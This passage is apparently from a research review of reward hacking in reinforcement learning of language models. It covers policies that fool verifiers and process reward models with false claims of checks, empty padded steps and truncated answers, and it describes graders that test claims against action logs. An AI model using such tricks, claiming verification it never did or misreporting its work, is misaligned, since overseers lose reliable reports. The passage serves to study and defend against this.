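The first term counts failing responses that now pass, and the second counts good responses that the claim spoils. Take $p = 0.5$. A loud claim with $\delta = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.3$ changes the reward by about −0.44, so training removes it. A quiet claim with $\delta = 0.05$ and $Q = 0.2$ changes it by +0.07, so training spreads it, even though it persuades the verifier less often. (All these values are invented.)

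The criterion's wording, "very verbose self-evaluation", leaves room for brief claims such as "I double-checked the dates", which a user might welcome. A verifier that flagged every such claim would also penalize honest reports of real checks.

In the most relevant experiment, a second run, Wang and colleagues no longer told the teacher to maximize the score and asked only for a complete answer. During reinforcement learning, the policy trained on this teacher's responses drifted into writing outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote, "Provide a quantitative example of 100,000 writes", but gave no such example. The verifier awarded 30 points out of 30. After 896 steps, 42.6% of responses contained at least five such bullet points, and stricter grading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some of those bullet points may have been legitimate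 advice.

An outline contains no claim that it is correct, so a rule against self-praise wouldn't exclude it. The run therefore shows that policies can exploit a verifier without self-praise if the verifier credits descriptions of missing content. It doesn't show that a penalty causes the switch, because Wang and colleagues changed the teacher's prompt and never penalized anything. Lyu and colleagues came closer to testing a penalty when they blocked exploited texts, but the policies switched to texts that were no subtler than the originals.

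In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a policy learned to manipulate its judge with outputs that included blatant self-assessment, even though the judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulative outputs, based on preliminary runs. They then rewrote the prompt to target the exact strategy, and gpt-oss-120b still failed to catch it. If a rule against obvious claims doesn't work, a policy can succeed without making subtler ones.

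A policy doesn't always find a way around a stricter judge. Simonds and colleagues' most explicit prompt kept the judge reliable to the end of the run. However, a judge can verify a Countdown answer with a line of arithmetic, so a policy's claims have little room to influence the verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the mix of verifier errors hardly changed during training, but their rubrics had no penalty for the policy to evade.

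The examples from He and colleagues can't settle whether less obvious claims also earn reward, because a reader looking for self-praise will find only the claims that look like it. A direct test would train policies with and without the penalty, delete every sentence about checking or compliance from their outputs, and have the training verifier grade the outputs again. If the penalized policy's score fell, less obvious claims had been earning some of its reward.

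*CARE* (2026) proposes updating the rubric throughout training because a fixed one may contain loopholes or miss new forms of reward hacking. It compares a response with an anchor, a second response with a similar rubric score. If the anchor is clearly better, the rubric has missed something and needs a new or rewritten criterion. For a claim like "I double-checked the dates", this works only if a person or an automated judge can tell which response has the dates right.

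## Process reward models used as the only training reward

A rubric has a fixed number of criteria, but when a process reward model (PRM) supplies the reward, the policy's output determines how many steps are scored and what they contain. The policy can raise its reward by adding sentences that score well, perhaps including claimed checks, or by leaving out steps that might score badly. Which of these works depends on how training combines the step scores.

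### How step scores become one reward

Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of a wrong solution 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. The policy then adds "I verified this" as a fourth step, and the PRM gives it 0.8. (All four scores are invented.)

| Rule | Reward without the claim | Reward with the claim | When an extra final step raises the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.40 | 0.80 | When it scores higher than the step before it |
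| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | Never |
| Sum | 1.60 | 2.40 | When its score is above zero |
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.60 | When it scores higher than the average of the other steps |
| Product | 0.108 | 0.086 | Never, if scores can't exceed 1 |

The same sentence doubles the reward under one rule, lowers it under another and makes no difference under a third.

The PRM's score of 0.8 is a mistake under every combining rule. Some PRMs estimate the chance that a solution will end in a correct answer, and a claim doesn't improve that chance once the answer is wrong. Others estimate whether each step is correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that a step's correctness can become ambiguous after the first error, and their prompt for judging steps counts everything after that error as wrong. Either kind of PRM should therefore give the claim a low score.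 The combining rule determines how much a mistaken high score affects the reward.

Using the minimum score protects against a claim added at the end, but not against one that replaces a weak step. If "I verified this" replaces the step that scored 0.3, the scores become 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the minimum rises to 0.4. A claim in the middle of a trace can also change the scores of later steps, because a PRM scores each step in the context of the text before it.

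When a PRM is used only to choose among finished answers, the rule for turning step scores into one answer score may hardly matter. Gadetsky and colleagues had four models write eight answers to each problem, then picked one answer either by its last step score or by the product of its step scores. For each model, average accuracy under the two rules differed by at most one point. But these models had not trained against the PRM, so training had not rewarded them for exploiting the difference between the rules.

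### Eight edits to fixed traces

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) combined each PRM's step scores into a single reward using a rule suited to that PRM. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success at each step, so they used its last score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to find the first error, so they used its lowest score.

The original solutions came from ProcessBench, a public collection of mathematics solutions in which human annotators marked the first error. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit to them, four that preserve the meaning and four that damage the solution or its connection to the question. The table gives the average change in reward for the 7-billion-parameter version of each PRM.

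| Edit | What changes | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The wording of a step | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| More words | A step becomes wordier | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Fewer words | A step becomes more concise | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Reordering | The order of statements within a step | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Question shuffling | The solution appears under a different question | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Numerical change | The numbers in the question, but not in the solution | −0.45 | −0.85 |
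| Hallucination | A step gains an unfounded assumption | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Question removal | The PRM receives only the solution | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Simple rewording changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1, which is some reassurance that tone alone won't raise a PRM's scores much. The results for damaged solutions are less reassuring, especially for Skywork, whose score fell by only 0.15 on average when an unfounded assumption was added to a step.

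Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the two PRMs have opposite weaknesses, but their numbers don't support this for question shuffling. In the text, they describe Skywork's changes as peaking near −0.8 and Qwen's as staying near zero. But the averages in their table are −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen, which would make Qwen more sensitive.

None of the edits adds a claimed check. The two closest add either extra words that assert nothing new or an unfounded assumption. In the published example of an unfounded assumption, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20. Like "I verified this" with no check behind it, that sentence is unsupported and contributes nothing to the math. However, an assumption can contradict the problem, while a claimed check is consistent with the earlier steps. A PRM that mainly detects contradictions would be more likely to penalize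 the assumption.

All sixteen averages are negative, so no edit raised either PRM's reward on average. But Tiwari and colleagues chose the edits to test whether scores stay steady or fall, and a claimed check might have a different effect. Measuring this would take little work. Someone could add a claimed check to the wrong solutions in ProcessBench, add a neutral sentence of the same length to a second copy, and compare the scores under each rule.

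### Consistency within the text

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) give another reason to think that PRMs respond to contradictions. Most of their experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM with the last-step rule. They removed the question, changed its numbers, paired it with another solution or cut some solution steps, and measured how far the reward moved in either direction.

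Removing the question changed the reward the least. Of the three changes to the question, changing its numbers had the largest effect, particularly on school-level problems. Removing every step except the final boxed answer also changed the reward a lot. The PRM's choices among answers improved accuracy even without the question. When it picked the best of 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for the model without selection.

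Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reward models assess a solution's coherence more than whether it follows from the question. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Solutions often repeat the question's numbers and conditions, so a PRM can infer much of a missing question from the solution. When the question is present but its numbers differ from the solution's, the PRM can penalize the mismatch. That would make the PRM's behavior reasonable rather than superficial.

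Both explanations suggest that a claimed check could go unnoticed. In the wrong solution to $4x - 6 = 18$ from the first section, "substituting back confirms the answer" doesn't contradict anything else on the page, so a reader has to do the substitution to see that the claim is false. Xu and colleagues didn't test any claims of this kind. They also measured only the size of each change in score, not its direction, so their results can't show which additions raise a score.

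### Training against two PRMs

Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school contest. The only reward came from a PRM, which was the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM in one run and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the other.

In the Skywork run, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one correct answer on a contest with 30 problems a year. In the Qwen run, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

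Outcome judges also accept openings like this, which is a mistake because their task is to determine whether the answer is correct. The Qwen PRM's task is only to find incorrect steps, and this sentence contains no error. Under the minimum rule, each further step can lower the reward. In the invented trace, stopping after the first step would raise the reward from 0.3 to 0.9.

Claimed checks are more likely to appear in the Skywork run, because the last-step rule rewards the policy for ending with whatever kind of sentence scores best. Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy's outputs as elaborate but flawed reasoning. They don't print examples or count how often the policy claimed to have checked something, so we can't tell whether such claims spread during the run.

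The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was also too weak for these problems. It solves almost none of them, so nearly every answer that training could reinforce was wrong. A stronger policy on easier problems would produce some correct solutions for the PRM to reward, and other studies have found real improvement under those conditions before the policy began to exploit the PRM.

### How much of the gain was style

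Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much of the Skywork reward came from style by rephrasing the trained policy's answers without changing their meaning. They used problems from the 2025 contest, which were not part of the training. The average reward was 0.246 for the original model and 0.641 for the trained one, and it fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

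Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the rest to content. Their calculation assumes that rephrasing affects only the style that the policy learned, but rephrasing may lower the score of any text a little. The average drop in the earlier tests was 0.02, but that was for the larger Skywork model, and they report no matching figure for the smaller one. If rephrasing alone lowered the score by 0.05, the share due to learned style would be $0.119/0.395$, or about 30%. Rephrasing the original model's answers as well would have measured this effect.

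The remaining 57% includes anything that survives rephrasing, so it isn't necessarily better mathematics, and accuracy in training stayed near zero. Rephrasing might turn "I verified this" into "I have confirmed this", which still claims a check that was never done. If the policy had learned to write such claims, much of their effect would probably count as content. The 43% therefore can't be used as an estimate of, or even an upper limit on, how much reward comes from claimed checks.

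### Why small effects can grow in training

Rewording had small effects on fixed traces, but reward rose a lot during training. This may be partly because the tests on fixed traces used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Tiwari and colleagues also searched automatically for text that raises the scores of wrong solutions, and the search worked much better on the smaller model.

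Even with the same PRM, a small average effect can matter because GRPO rewards an answer for scoring higher than the others in its group, however narrow the margin. Suppose that eight wrong answers would each score 0.10, and that a claimed check adds 0.02 to two of them. The mean is 0.105 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so the two answers with the claim get an advantage of

$$\frac{0.12 - 0.105}{0.0087} \approx +1.7,$$

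and each of the others gets about −0.6. These are the same advantages as when a judge gives two answers 1 and six answers 0. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the difference between a bonus of 0.02 and a bonus of 1.

Real scores also vary for other reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.05, answers with the claim get an advantage only about 0.4 higher on average than answers without it. But this difference favors the claim consistently across prompts, while the other variation tends to cancel out.

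Training can also find changes that no one thought to test. The eight edits keep most of the solution in place, so they couldn't have revealed that a single opening sentence would earn full reward. An average also hides the cases where an edit raises the reward. Adding words changed Skywork's reward by −0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so some of the wordier versions probably scored higher than the originals, and reinforcement learning favors those versions. A claimed check that changed scores by 0.02 in a test on fixed traces could therefore become common during training.

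### Summed rewards and empty steps

Adding up the step scores rewards padding most directly. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a summed PRM reward. They also rewarded correct answers, so the PRM was not the only reward, but the policy still exploited the PRM.

In one example, the problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The policy's steps include "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", which the PRM scored between 0.93 and 0.96 although none of them contains a formula or a number. Later steps such as "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The scores added up to a return of 146.42. With the weights in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer earns 5, so 40 steps at 0.125 each would earn as much as a correct answer.

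"Plug numbers into formula" is not a claimed check, but like a false claim of one, it mentions work that the policy hasn't done. The method of labeling the PRM's training data may explain the phrase's high score. Another model tried to finish the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step before the answer leaves the problem about as solvable as it was, so it can easily pass this test. "I verified this" could also pass if the other model can still reach the right answer after it.

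After one pass through the training data, accuracy on the MATH benchmark dropped from 24.9% to 11.2%. A policy that received only the reward for correct answers reached 30.6%. Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by taking correct solutions and either adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step in the middle. The padded versions earned a higher return than the originals. This experiment is close to the test needed for claimed checks, because it adds text to a solution and leaves the rest unchanged.

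They proposed two corrections. The first, Clip, replaces each step score $r$ with $\min(r - \eta, 0)$ for a threshold $\eta$, so only steps that score below the threshold change the total, and they lower it. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, with a special case near the end. Most of the terms cancel, so the total equals the first step's score. In the invented trace, the total is 0.9 under Delta and −0.7 under Clip with a threshold of 0.7, with or without the claim. With both corrections and the reward for correct answers, accuracy reached 31.4%.

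Both corrections depend on that additional reward. With the PRM alone, Delta would reward a response only for a good first step. Clip would give any response with no bad steps the maximum reward, which is zero, even if it contained no solution.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that summed rewards also fail when the PRM is the only source of reward. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed by training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. In one example of how this begins, the first three steps of a solution set out the approach, and several later steps contain errors. The update based on summed rewards made the first three steps more likely and the faulty steps less likely. Enough updates like this train a policy to produce the outline of an approach without the steps that carry it out.

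### The minimum and disappearing solutions

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with an approximate minimum, which gives low scores most of the weight. With their settings, the reward for the invented trace would be 0.328 without the claim and 0.330 with it. They also trained with RLOO, which compares each answer with the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. The difference of 0.002 therefore stays small, while GRPO could magnify it because it does divide by the standard deviation.

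The change delayed the exploitation until about step 270. The best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, slightly better than the 48.3% from training with reference answers alone. Later, the policy began to write replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow. When they included reference answers for a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and the best average rose to 53.3%.

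Gadetsky and colleagues used the same method with a PRM trained on human labels and saw similar collapses. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training failed in fewer than 50 steps. They also trained a PRM from the same base model on the same solutions without correctness labels, using the base model's estimates of where the first error was. Two of the three policies completed training against this PRM with no signs of exploitation. The third, Qwen2.5-7B, began to exploit it around step 100. Given an equation with an absolute value, it correctly explained that there were two cases and then stopped without solving them.

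When the two PRMs chose the best of eight answers, average accuracy was almost identical (60.1% and 60.0%). Their skill at selecting answers therefore did not predict how they would perform as rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues did not fully establish why one was more robust than the other.

In all of these cases the responses got shorter, as one would expect when the reward is the minimum step score. This rule may well suppress claimed checks, since a policy that writes a single sentence has no room for them, but it also suppresses real ones. Suppose an early step scores 0.3, and the policy then substitutes its wrong answer back into the equation, notices the mistake and corrects it in steps that all score 0.9. The minimum stays at 0.3, so the correction earns no more credit than an empty claim would, while the last-step reward rises to 0.9.

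This is a drawback, because checking can improve a solution. Cheng and colleagues point out that a policy's tendency to adopt rewarded patterns isn't always harmful, and give backtracking and verification as examples of useful patterns. Summing step rewards would reward such steps, but it would also reward text that claims a check without doing one. Averaging also has problems. *FAPO* (2025) describes a training run in which the reward was the proportion of correct steps before the first detected error. The policy improved at first, then learned to leave out uncertain steps and stopped improving. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists both overly short solutions and meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking.

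### PRMs that write out their own verification

Most of the PRMs above return a number for each step without written reasoning. A PRM that writes out its verification is more likely to catch a false claim, because it can carry out the substitution that the policy only mentioned.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built such a model, called ThinkPRM. It writes a comment on each step of a solution and then labels the step correct or incorrect. In a published example about the surface area of a block with a corner cut out, ThinkPRM recalculates the original area of 40 before it labels the first step correct. It was trained on about 8,000 step labels and found errors better than conventional PRMs trained on about 100 times as many.

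Its training data may include claimed checks without sound reasoning behind them. A larger model wrote the example verifications, and the researchers kept those whose labels matched the human labels, provided they had the right format and weren't too long. They didn't require the reasoning between the labels to be sound, and they acknowledge that some spurious examples may remain. A verification that just says "this seems right" could pass the filter if the step was correct. A PRM trained on such examples may learn to write unsupported claims.

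The study tested ThinkPRM on finding errors and on choosing or guiding solutions, but not as a training reward. *ScalePRM* used PRMs as a training reward, without reference answers. A policy trained with a PRM that explains its labels averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for a policy trained with a PRM that gives only labels and 43.9% for one rewarded for matching reference answers. Random rewards brought no improvement, so the gain came from the PRM's judgments. On ProcessBench, however, the PRM that explains its labels was slightly worse at finding errors than the labels-only PRM (F1 of 65.7 versus 67.5).

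The reward in these runs was the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution, not a sum or minimum of step scores. The policy received it only if the response had one answer, in the required format, with nothing after it. A response with a claimed check after the answer therefore gets no reward, but a claimed check before the answer can still affect the verdict.

*ScalePRM* also describes a reward weighted 60% on the verdict and 40% on the share of steps labeled correct. If one of three steps is labeled correct and the policy adds a claim that is also labeled correct, the share rises from one third to one half. The reward then rises by $0.4 \times (1/2 - 1/3) \approx 0.07$, even if the solution is still judged wrong.

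So written verification helps only if the PRM does the calculation and the combining rule doesn't reward the claim regardless. *FAPO* used a reward model that writes out its reasoning, and the policy still learned to skip uncertain steps. *ScalePRM* reports that policies also exploited its PRMs that write explanations, although changes to the reward brought this under control. None of these studies measured what score a PRM gives to "I verified this" when the PRM writes out its verification and the solution contains no check.

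## Graders that test the claim against a record

A PRM that writes out its verification may still accept "I verified this" without doing any calculation. A grader can instead check whether the claimed verification took place. To do this, it needs a record, such as a log of tool calls, or some way to repeat the work.

The grader first extracts each claimed check and restates it as an action with an object and a result. It then identifies the action or calculation that would count as that check, and looks for it in the log or repeats it. If the log contains no such check, the sentence claiming it gets no credit. The simplest way to ensure this is to delete the sentence before scoring the output. The score is then $s(x)$ instead of $s(x + c)$, and the claim's effect $\Delta$ is zero.

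Deleting the claim is safer than showing a judge both the claim and the record. Brown and colleagues' judges often investigated a run, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to a false note. A simple program can compare a restated claim with a structured log without being influenced by the wording. But a language model still has to extract the claims, and it will miss some. Training would favor the phrasings it misses.

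### A claim about a test run

Suppose a coding agent repairs a function that reads dates and ends its report with "I ran the full test suite and all 42 tests pass." According to the log, the agent ran the suite at step 6, when 41 tests passed and one failed. It edited the function at step 7 and wrote its report at step 8.

The restated claim is that the agent ran the suite on the final version of the code and that 42 tests passed. The log contains no run on the final version, so the claim is unsupported. A grader that only searched the log for a test command would still accept it, because the log contains a run from before the last edit, which had a different result.

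The grader can run the test suite itself. If all 42 tests pass, the agent's statement about the result was true, although the agent had no basis for it. A grader that only reruns the tests would credit the agent for a check that the log shows it never made, while one that only reads the log might reject working code.

A matching log entry isn't always enough either. If the suite contains no test for dates, it will pass no matter what the agent does to the function. So the grader also has to check whether the logged test could have failed. It can do this by running the same tests on the code from before the repair. If they pass there too, they can't detect the bug that the agent was supposed to fix.

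### A substitution that leaves no log entry

For the wrong solution to $4x - 6 = 18$ from the first section, the grader only has to substitute $x = 3$ itself. The left side comes to 6, not 18, so the grader rejects both the claim and the answer.

The harder case is a model that writes "x = 6. Substituting back confirms the answer" without showing the substitution. The grader calculates 18, so the answer is right, but this doesn't show whether the model did the substitution. The coding agent couldn't run the test suite without leaving a log entry, so a missing entry meant it hadn't run the suite. A model can substitute without the grader seeing it, so missing text is weaker evidence than a missing log entry.

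Suppose that half of all claimed substitutions happened and that the model didn't write out half of those (both figures are invented). Out of 100 claims, 25 describe substitutions that happened but weren't written out, and 50 describe substitutions that never happened. A grader that labels all 75 claims false is wrong about a third of them. Repeating the calculation can't separate the two groups, because the result is the same whether or not the model did the substitution.

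The grader can avoid the problem by giving credit only for work it can see. It then scores the answer on the repeated calculation and gives no credit for the sentence claiming a check. A model gets credit for checking only if it writes out the substitution. A model may still have made a check it didn't write down, and Zhao and colleagues found that a written check may not have influenced the answer.

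Some claims are also hard or impossible to test. To test "I derived the result a second way", the grader has to find a second derivation, which may be as hard as solving the problem. "I double-checked everything" can't be tested because it doesn't specify a calculation. Substitution catches only errors made after the equation was set up. If the equation came from a misread word problem, the wrong answer will satisfy it.

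### Quotations with a mark from the system

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a debate experiment that used an early version of this idea. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text and unverified if it didn't. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

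A debater could present any words as a quotation, but only words that appeared in the text received the verified mark. Claimed checks could work the same way, with the policy writing the sentence and the system that holds the log adding the mark if the log shows the check. The system would also have to remove any imitation marks the policy wrote, and the judge would have to know what a real mark means.

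A verified quotation shows that the words occur in the story, but not that they support the answer. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one of two answers, and half the time that answer was wrong. Judges that were language models chose correctly 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 76% when two models debated. Human judges were right 78% of the time with consultancy and 88% with debate. Both conditions had the same quotation tool, so it can't explain the difference, and verified quotations alone did little to protect the model judges from a one-sided case. The judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. A policy could mislead a grader in a similar way by performing and reporting only the checks that its answer is likely to pass.

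### Final answers given without the evidence

A grader can sometimes tell that a necessary check is missing without knowing the right answer. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) uses artificial tasks in which this is possible. A model sees a table of five candidates and has to say whether exactly one of them qualifies. One field reads "NOT_SUPPLIED", which the prompt defines as unknown, not false. The model may make one tool call to look up the value. Its final answer either names a candidate as established or states that no candidate is established.

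A program detects unsupported answers by filling in the missing field with each permitted value. If different values lead to different correct answers, the model needed to look up the field. An "established" answer given without that lookup is unsupported, even if it is correct.

Qwen3-32B gave 33 unsupported answers in 512 responses, or 6.4%. It called the tool in 469 of the other 479. Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 responses and gave no unsupported answers. The models had different prompts and tool formats, so the comparison shows only that the failure depends on the set-up.

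Calling an answer established implies that the evidence is sufficient but doesn't report a lookup, so these answers are not claimed checks. In an exploratory reading of 34 Qwen traces, six came closer by stating the likely result of the lookup the model hadn't made. Bronder leaves this count out of the statistical results because the coding of the individual traces wasn't preserved.

The next experiment resumed from the point at which Qwen had given each of the 33 answers and continued with one of three tool responses. The responses differed in only one character, a code that the prompt had explained. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the response contained evidence against them, and kept all 33 when it contained supporting evidence or no value. An extra turn without evidence changed no answers, which suggests that an automatic check should supply the missing record, not just another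 chance to respond.

In a separate set of 64 cases, Qwen gave 21 unsupported answers, of which ten were wrong and 11 were right by luck. A program detected all 21 and requested the missing evidence. Qwen then corrected the ten wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers rose from 43 to 64.

A judge with only the reference answer would have rewarded the 11 guesses that happened to be correct. Training with that reward would still favor doing the lookup on average, because guesses fail about half the time, but it would also reinforce the guesses that succeed. A grader that checks whether the lookup happened would give all 21 guesses the same verdict.

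The tasks make it unusually easy to identify the missing evidence. Only one field is missing, its location is visible, and the program has a list of its possible values. In ordinary work, deciding which missing evidence matters may be the hardest part. The experiment also provides little evidence about unnecessary checks. All 32 control cases, which already contained enough information, stayed correct, but the experiment deliberately supplied redundant evidence in 30 of them.

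### Ten announced fixes

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* examines ten claimed fixes, all from one agent that coordinated a platform used by other agents. The agent announced them as fixes to the platform's code, with labels such as "PASS" or "verification passed". The researchers, who also operate the agent, searched the file named in each announcement for the code that the announcement described.

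The four failures behind the 40% rate may all have come from wrong filenames or problems with the search, rather than missing fixes. In two cases, the researchers found the code in a different file from the one announced. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in a directory that the search hadn't covered. In the fourth, the expected text was in the announced file, and the researchers couldn't reproduce their own negative verdict.

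Another of their tests required that someone had modified the file at or after the announcement, and three claims failed. But a fix normally comes before its announcement, so an honest claim would fail this test unless someone edited the file again.

A grader that compares claims with code faces the same choices. If it searches only the named file, it rejects real fixes when the claim names the wrong file. If it searches everywhere, it may accept similar code that was there for another reason. The audit didn't run the code, so it can't show whether the fixes worked. It also didn't check whether the agent did the verification it announced.

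### Misleading tool output

A log can also mislead the grader if a tool's output misdescribes what the tool did. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an example from a research assistant for a historical archive. One tool searched at most the first million characters of a document, but when it found nothing, it reported that it had "Searched the FULL text". In one document, a search term first appeared at character 1,000,072, just past that limit.

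An agent that relies on this output might write "I searched the whole document, and the term does not appear." A grader would find in the log a search of the right document for the right term, with a result that matches the claim. But the search stopped before it reached the term, so it couldn't have exposed the error.

Jeffries tested 40 cases with two versions of the tool's output, one misleading and one clear. For each case, three LLM verifiers read the same false answer with each version and judged whether the tool output supported it. The cases covered four defects, ten cases each:

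| What the misleading output did | False answers accepted, misleading output | False answers accepted, clear output |
|---|---|---|
| Hid a limit on the search | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hid how many results existed | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Presented an estimate as exact | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gave an ID number without its numbering system | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The wording of the tool output changed all 90 verdicts for the first three defects. Labeling the numbering system in the clear version of the ID numbers helped the verifiers only slightly.

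The same wording misled agents built on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With the misleading output, between 62% and 100% of their answers contained an unsupported claim, depending on the defect. The clear output reduced this to 8%, 0% and 20% for the first three defects, but the rate for ID numbers was still 94%. The clear output sometimes included instructions on how to treat the result, so better information may not explain all of the improvement.

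The false answers overstated what a search had found. For example, one stated that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920 and that the search had returned all of them, when 4,772 documents matched. The false answers didn't contain the words "I checked", but the result should carry over well to claims about searches, because the grader would test those claims against the same output.

Another test used 46 false answers that agents had written after reading the misleading output. It varied whether the verifiers also received the missing facts and whether they judged each answer's support or its correctness. Each percentage is based on 92 verdicts.

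| Question | Accepted with tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifiers about correctness made no difference until they had the facts, and even then they often accepted false answers as supported. So a log for grading should record both the text the tool printed and what the tool did, such as how many characters it searched and how many results matched. The grader should also have to decide whether the answer is correct.

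### Explanations in place of a record

A model's own explanation is often the only evidence of its work. Zhu, Truong and colleagues tested whether explanations help people and models tell right answers from wrong ones in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). Nineteen students and three language models judged whether 40 answers to competition mathematics problems were correct, with and without the explanations.

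| Rater | Accuracy with the answer only | Accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Language models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Language models, after brief reasoning | 85.0% | 90.8% |

Each student rated eight answers in each condition, so the difference between 83.6% and 80.9% is about four ratings out of 152. This is too small to show that explanations helped or hurt the students.

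The rise from 55.0% to 84.8% probably overstates how much reading the explanation helps the language models, because Zhu and colleagues selected the 40 answers so that immediate verdicts without an explanation would be wrong about half the time. When the raters reasoned briefly themselves, accuracy rose to 85.0%, about the same as when they read the explanation. This agrees with Zhou's finding that a judge does much better when it first works out its own answer.

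The study's main measure gives equal weight to four groups of answers:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{FN}}}{4}.$$

The raters' verdicts without the explanation determine the groups. For example, the false positives (FP) are the wrong answers that raters accepted without the explanation, and $v_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of these that raters correctly reject with it. A rater that accepts everything scores 0.5, because it is right about all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

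For Tulu3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, $v_{\text{FP}}$ fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after training on preferences between responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made explanations of wrong answers more convincing. But the model wrote new answers after training, so its remaining mistakes may instead have been harder to spot.

Two methods that added new information improved the overall measure. One rewrote explanations of mathematics answers after comparing them with other sampled solutions, and the other rewrote explanations of factual answers after an external fact-check. Changing the style of explanations or how confident they sounded didn't improve the measure. An unbacked "I verified this" adds confidence but no new information, so it probably wouldn't help raters catch errors. The study doesn't measure whether such a sentence makes raters accept more wrong answers.

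### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

Developers can also withhold the reasoning trace from the grader. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed early guidelines for reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines say automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

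Training hasn't always followed this recommendation. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an OpenAI post disclosing that graders had access to the chain of thought (CoT) during some of the training of recent models. The guideline is also meant to do more than stop false claims. Developers read the reasoning to detect misbehavior, and a policy rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what the grader scores highly, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

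Claims in a hidden trace can't directly influence the grader, so $\Delta$ is zero for them. They may still become more common, because GRPO reinforces the hidden trace along with the answer. If traces with "I verified this" lead to accepted answers more often, training will reinforce that sentence too.

A claim in the final answer can still influence the score, which is why He and colleagues added rubric criteria against self-evaluation. Hiding the trace may also make such a claim harder to test. If the answer says "I checked this by substitution" but the substitution appears only in the trace, the grader can't tell whether the model did the check. Judges of web agents also recognized fewer real successes when the agents' reasoning was removed.

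A grader can read the log of actions without seeing the reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the runs with violations when it read only the action log, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. The published account doesn't give the number of runs or explain the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra was also acting as a monitor, not as a grader in training, and Exame mentions other experiments in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. Still, the result is consistent with the web-agent runs with invented progress.

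For tool use, a grader could therefore extract claims from the final answer and compare them with the action log, without seeing the trace. The policy must not be able to edit that log. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage of agent transcripts to help investigate incidents. The same storage could protect a log used for grading.

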